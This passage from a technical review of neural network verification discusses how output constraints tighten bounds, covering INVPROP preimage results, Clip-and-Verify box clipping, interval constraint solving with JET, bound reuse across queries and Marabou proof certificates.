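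The last two columns give a fairer measure of the benefit of dual optimization than the comparison with DeepSRGR, and the difference between them is small: of 200 queries, 149 were verified without INVPROP and 154 with it. Some of the other 46 may have real counterexamples, in which case no sound method could verify them. The large difference in time between DeepSRGR and the other two columns doesn't measure this benefit, because DeepSRGR ran on CPUs with no time limit and never split a query into cases, whereas α,β-CROWN used a GPU and branch and bound.

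Average times fell on three networks, including a drop to less than a fifth of the original time on the third network. The average may have risen on the second network because one more query was verified there. If the averages cover only verified queries, the total time on that network rose by about 85 seconds, which a single hard query could account for.

The second test used a YOLO-based object-detection network from the 2023 verification competition. It has 167,000 neurons and five residual layers, and takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. Of the 464 queries, α,β-CROWN verified 348 within four seconds each without tightening any hidden layer's bounds, so Kotha and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with and without INVPROP on the other 116. Without INVPROP, it verified 48 and timed out on the rest. With INVPROP on only the last two hidden layers, it verified 6 that had previously timed out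 and was faster on almost all the others it could verify.

This shows that output constraints can help on a network far too large for thousands of LPs per query. But the gain is modest, at six more queries out of 116, or just over 1% of all 464. The results also don't show how much of the gain comes from γ. A control that tightened the same layers for the same time with γ held at 0 would separate the effect of the output constraint from that of the extra optimization.

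### Results on preimages

INVPROP's largest gains come from bounding preimages. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that lead to them. A robustness query tries to show that the preimage of the violating outputs is empty. In control problems the preimage usually isn't empty, and the aim is to enclose it as tightly as possible. For example, an engineer may want to know which earlier states a controller would steer into a known unsafe state. DeepSRGR's shrinking input box can serve a similar purpose. Yang and colleagues used the box's final volume to compute an upper bound on the share of inputs that an aircraft collision-avoidance network could misclassify. In more than three quarters of their tests, this bound was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's.

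INVPROP encloses a preimage with half-spaces. For each chosen direction c, it finds a lower bound on cᵀx over the inputs that satisfy the output constraint, so the preimage lies in the half-space where cᵀx is at least that bound. The hidden-neuron bounds don't depend on c, so INVPROP can compute them once and reuse them for every direction.

The main benchmark is the double integrator, in which a small network controls an object's position and velocity. The task is to find the preimage, the set of states from which the object would reach an obstacle ten steps later. Kotha and colleagues joined ten copies of the system into a 21-layer network and enclosed the preimage with 40 half-planes. They compared the result with that of ReBreach-LP, which uses LPs but computes its hidden-neuron bounds without the output constraint.

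| Double integrator | ReBreach-LP | INVPROP |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the enclosure divided by true area | 4,021 | 1.46 |
| Time (seconds) | 42.9 | 17.9 |

ReBreach-LP also split the input region into parts, which INVPROP didn't need to do. Both areas are estimates from a million sampled inputs, but sampling error can't explain a more than 2,500-fold difference. Part of the difference may arise because INVPROP bounds each new step against the original obstacle, so it doesn't pass on errors from the enclosures it computed for earlier steps. Kotha and colleagues left out a newer version of the competing method because it was numerically unstable over ten steps, though they say INVPROP also did better than that version in preliminary tests.

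The second control problem is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has six dimensions. The paper's numbers for it don't agree. In the text, INVPROP's enclosure is 257 times smaller than ReBreach-LP's and its run is 3.29 times faster. In the table, the volumes are 0.064 and 0.0000249, a ratio of about 2,570, and the times are 662 and 214 seconds, a ratio of 3.1. A misplaced decimal point in either the text or the table would explain the difference in the volume ratios. The volumes cover the three position coordinates, so a ratio of 2,570 means an enclosure about 14 times narrower per coordinate on average, and a ratio of 257 means one about 6 times narrower.

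A third test measures how much tightness INVPROP loses by using a relaxation. The network is a classifier with two inputs and an extra output for data unlike its training examples, and the task is to enclose the inputs that it classifies as similar to those examples. An exact MILP produced a region 1.47 times the true size in 1,562 seconds. INVPROP took under 4 seconds, but its region was 4.39 times the true size. Dividing the input region into quadrants reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. The divided version can be tighter than the MILP because the true region isn't convex, so a single convex enclosure has to include some space outside it.

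### Why the gains differ so much

The input regions in the control problems cover most of the possible states, so the forward bounds are very wide and nearly all the useful information is in the output constraint. A robustness query starts from a small region around one image, so its forward bounds are much tighter, and many neurons have only one possible phase before the verifier uses the output constraint.

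In the earlier network with pre-activation values x and x + 1, the output constraint restricts x to [0, 0.01]. How much this tightens the bounds depends on the starting region. The interval for x becomes 400 times narrower if x starts in [−2, 2], but only 3 times narrower if x starts in [−0.01, 0.02].

The number of inputs also affects how much an output constraint tightens the bounds. The control problems have two or six inputs, so one constraint can remove much of each input's range. An MNIST image has 784, and many small changes spread over hundreds of pixels can satisfy a linear constraint. The constraint may therefore rule out most combinations of pixel values while hardly narrowing the range of any one pixel. The same applies to neurons in a wide layer.

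The two kinds of test also measure success differently. Any reduction in a preimage's volume counts, and reductions in several coordinates multiply. A robustness query counts only if the proof succeeds, so tighter bounds don't change the score on queries that were already easy or that remain too hard. The baselines differ as well. α,β-CROWN can make up for loose bounds by splitting a query into cases, and it verified 149 of the 200 MNIST queries that way or from its initial bounds. In the control tests, INVPROP was compared with a method that did not use the output constraint to tighten its hidden-neuron bounds.

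### Later work

Some more recent methods don't tighten every hidden layer this way. *PREMAP* (2024) encloses preimages by finding a linear upper bound on the output in terms of the inputs, such as y ≤ x₁ + 2 in the small network. It then splits the input region, or on ReLU phases, and repeats the calculation in each part. With linear lower bounds, the same method finds regions entirely inside the preimage. These regions can be used to prove that at least a certain share of inputs leads to a given output, which an enclosure such as INVPROP's can't.

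The robustness comparison also depends on a 2023 version of α,β-CROWN. The version that won the 2025 competition includes a newer way to use output constraints, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). They argue that reoptimizing every hidden-neuron bound during branch and bound takes far more time than the tighter bounds save. Their method instead applies linear constraints to bounds that the verifier has already computed.

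## Output constraints during branch and bound

Once a solver starts splitting a query into cases, the total computation for a bound analysis grows with the number of cases that use it. For a typical ten-job Decima query, one backward pass requires solving about 22,000 LPs, so running it in 1,000 cases would require about 22 million. The solver can instead run the pass once, before the first split. Every violating input in a case also violates the original query, so the conditional bounds from that pass stay correct throughout the search, but they don't tighten as the solver fixes more phases.

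### When solvers recompute bounds

Marabou's default bound analysis, DeepPoly, needs no LP solver, so it is fast enough to update the bounds at every new search state. Shmuel and Katz ran their partial multi-neuron relaxation, which includes a backward pass, only before the search because they judged that repeating it after each split would take far too long.

Other solvers recompute even less. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations of methods such as β-CROWN keep the hidden-neuron bounds from the start of the search and then focus on the output bound. In their example, a network has hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, and 800 to 1,600 of these neurons are unfixed. Propagating bounds through this network again can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the verifier's existing linear bounds over a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

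Marabou's search still uses the output constraint. At each state, the default procedure that Wu and colleagues describe looks for an assignment that violates the activation functions as little as possible while satisfying a relaxation of the query's constraints. Those constraints include the negated property, so it can help to close a case or choose the next split. However, the default search doesn't solve a separate optimization problem for each neuron's bounds.

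### Clipping the input box

Clip-and-Verify derives its output constraint from a linear bound that the verifier already computes. Suppose the property is y ≥ 0, and CROWN's linear lower bound on y is negative somewhere in the input box, so the property is not yet proven. The property holds wherever the bound is positive, so every violating input lies in the half-space where the bound is zero or negative.

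An example network from Zhou and colleagues has x₁ in [−1, 2], x₂ in [−2, 1] and

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, y = a₁ − a₂.

The forward bounds are [−2, 22] for z₁ and [−13, 5] for z₂. With the lines a₁ ≥ z₁ and a₂ ≤ 5(z₂ + 13)/18, CROWN gives

y ≥ (78 − 7x₁ − 121x₂)/18.

The minimum is −19/6, so the property is still open. But a violation now requires 7x₁ + 121x₂ ≥ 78.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to fit this half-space. For each input, it sets the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for the remaining input. With x₁ = 2, the constraint requires x₂ ≥ 64/121, or about 0.53. With x₂ = 1, it requires x₁ ≥ −43/7, which already holds throughout the box. The new box has 16% of the original area, and the upper bounds fall from 22 to 4.3 for z₁ and from 5 to 2.5 for z₂. For a single half-space, this method finds the smallest box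 that contains all the points in the original box that satisfy the constraint, in time proportional to the number of inputs.

Case splits also produce half-spaces. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the case where the first neuron is inactive gives x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Clipping the original box with this constraint gives x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7, so z₂ is at most −2.71. Both neurons are therefore inactive, y = 0, and the case is closed. In deeper layers, z isn't a linear function of the inputs, so the verifier uses the neuron's linear bounds instead. For example, if a case assumes z ≥ 0, the linear upper bound on z must also be at least 0.

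The case where the first neuron is active contains a real counterexample at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, where z₁ = 1, z₂ = 2 and y = −1. This input satisfies 7x₁ + 121x₂ ≥ 78, so clipping with the output half-space correctly keeps it.

### Tightening one neuron at a time

Shrinking the box loses information because a box can't represent a slanted boundary. In the inactive case above, the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5/7 is inside the clipped box but has z₁ = 2, which violates z₁ ≤ 0. Complete clipping avoids this by bounding each neuron over the intersection of the box and the half-space.

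To bound z₂ from above in the inactive case, complete clipping chooses a multiplier β ≥ 0 and maximizes z₂ − βz₁ over the original box. As with INVPROP's multiplier γ, every β ≥ 0 gives a correct bound. The maximum is

- 5 − 22β for β up to 1/7,
- 2 − β for β between 1/7 and 5,
- 2β − 13 for β above 5.

The upper bound on z₂ is lowest at β = 5, where it equals −3. The input x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives z₂ = −3, so the bound is exact.

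| | Upper bound on z₁ | Upper bound on z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Original box | 22 | 5 |
| Relaxed clipping, output half-space | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Relaxed clipping, first neuron inactive | 2 | −2.71 |
| Complete clipping, first neuron inactive | 0 | −3 |

With n inputs, the slope changes at no more than n values of β, one for each input whose coefficient changes sign. The algorithm sorts these values and finds where the maximum stops falling, in time proportional to n log n. INVPROP needs gradient ascent because its multipliers pass through the relaxation of every layer. Complete clipping uses only functions that the verifier has already computed, all linear in the inputs. For one half-space, it finds the tightest bound those functions allow, but it can't correct looseness in the functions.

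With several half-spaces, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time. A single pass gives a correct bound, though not always the tightest. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with Gurobi, limited to ten iterations of its simplex method. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round and Gurobi took 2.47 seconds. Their mean errors were similar, at 0.00085 for clipping and 0.0007 for Gurobi. Some of the speed difference probably comes from running clipping on a GPU. When there are many unfixed neurons, Clip-and-Verify applies complete clipping only to the ones a scoring rule selects, and the others benefit from the smaller box.

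### Clipping repeatedly

A smaller box gives a tighter output bound, which can shrink the box again. In the small network from earlier, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = a₁ + a₂, suppose a violation requires y ≥ 1.9. If the current lower bound on x₁ is m, the triangle relaxations give

x₁ ≥ 0.425 + 0.525m.

Starting from m = −1, five rounds give lower bounds of −0.1, 0.37, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.82. With further rounds, these bounds approach 0.895, so the lower bound on z₁ approaches −0.105. The exact bound is −0.1, and a single LP over the whole network gave only −1.1.

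Clip-and-Verify spreads these rounds over the search. When it splits the input region, it clips each half with the half-space it found for the whole region, then computes new bounds. Zhou and colleagues found that clipping after the split usually works better than clipping before it. In their example network, splitting at x₁ = 0.5 raises the lower bound that the output half-space places on x₂ from 0.53 to 0.62 in the left half, where x₁ ≤ 0.5.

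### Results with and without clipping

When a verifier splits the input region, each split only moves one side of the box, so all the half-spaces come from the output. Comparing runs with and without clipping therefore isolates the effect of the output constraint much better than the Marabou experiments do. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison inside α,β-CROWN on the competition benchmarks ACAS Xu (aircraft collision-avoidance networks), lsnc (neural controllers), and nn4sys (networks that replace parts of computer systems).

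| Subproblems (total time) | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million (115 s) | 7.15 million (281 s) | 4.44 million (1,581 s) |
| Relaxed, before splitting | 92.4 million (99 s) | 3.12 million (151 s) | 2.69 million (1,194 s) |
| Relaxed, after splitting | 66.4 million (98 s) | 2.56 million (150 s) | 2.30 million (1,166 s) |
| Complete | 5.3 million (84 s) | 1.53 million (169 s) | 2.14 million (2,846 s) |

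On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the total time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it removed barely more subproblems than relaxed clipping, and the total time rose by 80%. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks. The number of verified properties hardly changed, rising from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and staying at 40 and 194 on the other two.

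The times without clipping may not be fully comparable with the others. Their row has a symbol that marks results from the 2024 competition report in another of the paper's tables, so they may come from different hardware. This wouldn't affect the comparison between the clipping methods.

Clipping made a much larger difference on three control problems, where the task is to prove that a controller stabilizes a system from a wide range of starting states. On the cart-pole problem, verification took 1,602 seconds without clipping, 484 with relaxed clipping and 142 with complete clipping, according to the conference slides by Zhou and colleagues. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN reached the three-day limit without clipping but finished in about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 with complete clipping. For the same quadrotor with a larger set of starting states, only complete clipping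 finished, in 29 hours. INVPROP's largest gains also came from control problems with few inputs and large input regions.

On image classifiers, the verifier usually splits on phases instead. With clipping, β-CROWN verified 351 properties on four benchmarks, up from 334. But the published algorithm for phase splitting clips with only the half-spaces from splits, so this gain isn't evidence that output constraints help.

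### Interval constraint solvers

An interval constraint solver treats the network's equations, the input bounds and the negated property as one set of constraints and uses each equation in every direction, so it doesn't need a separate backward pass. For example, given p = q + r, it updates the interval for each variable from the intervals for the other two.

This can prove the property y < 2.5 on the small network without an LP or a split:

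1. Since y ≥ 2.5 and neither a₁ nor a₂ exceeds 2, both are at least 0.5. Both neurons are therefore active, with z₁ and z₂ at least 0.5.
2. From z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≤ 1, it follows that x₂ ≥ −0.5. From z₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5, it follows that x₂ ≤ 0.5.
3. Now z₁ and z₂ are at most 1.5, so a₁ and a₂ must both be at least 1.
4. The same two equations then require x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, so x₂ = 0 and neither z₁ nor z₂ can exceed 1. The output is at most 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

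The solver stores only intervals, but it recovers the relation between the two neurons by propagating the constraint back to their shared inputs. In a wide layer, each weighted sum has many terms, so when the solver updates the bounds on one term, uncertainty in the others weakens the update.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, workshop presentation, July 2026) applies this approach in a solver called JET. When propagation stops making progress, JET halves the widest input interval and propagates again on each half. It also runs the network on the midpoint of each box to look for a counterexample. JET rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding error can't exclude a real violation.

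Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine queries from a benchmark of networks with a single hidden layer, with a limit of five minutes per query. JET found counterexamples for two of the small networks and timed out on the other seven. Marabou solved six, including the same two. Tsao and Talbot suggest two reasons for the timeouts: JET breaks each weighted sum into equations with three variables, which produces a very large set of constraints, and its intervals may be too loose. They didn't run JET without the output constraint, so these results don't measure how much that constraint helps.

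The experiment shows why careful rounding matters. With its search for counterexamples by direct attack switched off, α,β-CROWN reported "unsatisfiable" for two queries that had counterexamples, one on both CPU and GPU and the other on CPU only. (It made no mistakes on this benchmark in its competition configuration.) Any method that proves a property by finding an empty interval runs the same risk.

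### Reusing bounds for other cases and properties

A conditional bound remains valid for another query on the same network if every violating input of the new query is also a violating input of the old one. This is true when the new query has the same negated property on a smaller part of the input region, or a stricter negated property on the same region.

In the small network, the bound z₁ ≥ −0.1 holds for every input with y ≥ 1.9. A solver can reuse it for y ≥ 2.5, because every output of at least 2.5 is also at least 1.9. It can't reuse the bound for y ≥ 1.5, because the input x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = −1 gives y = 1.8 and z₁ = −0.2.

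Within one search, bounds from a parent case also hold in its subproblems, but bounds from one subproblem may not hold in the parent or in a neighbouring subproblem. Marabou therefore stores bounds and phases with the search depth at which it found them, and restores the earlier values when it backtracks. If a solver records impossible combinations of phases, a combination it ruled out using the negated property may still be possible for a different property. For example, the first neuron can't be inactive under the negated property y ≥ 2.5, but many inputs with y < 2.5 make it inactive.

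Clipped boxes are conditional in the same way. This matters when a property requires several conditions, such as f₁ ≥ 0 and f₂ ≥ 0, because a violation only has to break one. Zhou and colleagues describe collecting the half-spaces for all the conditions and applying them together. If a verifier intersected those half-spaces, it would discard inputs that break the first condition but provably satisfy the second. It should instead clip a separate box for each condition, which a GPU can do in one batch, or use the smallest box that contains all the clipped boxes. Intersecting the half-spaces is correct only when a violation must break every condition.

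### Proof certificates

Marabou can attach a certificate to an unsatisfiable answer, in the form of a tree that mirrors the search tree. At each leaf, a list of multipliers combines the linear constraints into a single equation that cannot hold within the variables' bounds. Bounds that depend on an activation function appear as lemmas, each with its own multipliers.

In principle, this format can include conditional bounds. The negated property is part of the query, so the certificate can use it as a premise. For y ≥ 2.5, combining a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5 with a₂ ≤ 2 gives a₁ ≥ 0.5, which the checker can confirm with one subtraction. The ReLU rule then gives z₁ ≥ 0.5 as a lemma. Every LP bound can be derived by combining constraints in this way, with a multiplier for each constraint. If an LP solver returns slightly inaccurate multipliers, the checker can still get a correct bound by redoing the arithmetic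 exactly and using the variables' intervals to bound any remainder.

It is unclear whether Marabou can do this for its own backward pass. Wu and colleagues state that proof production works with only some of Marabou's features and does not yet support parallel solving. Their description of the proof module doesn't mention the forward-backward analysis. That analysis uses an external LP solver, so Marabou would have to collect the solver's multipliers and convert them to its own proof format. For a large network, the pass would produce many sets of multipliers, one for each LP, but the certificate would need only the multipliers that the final contradiction depends on.
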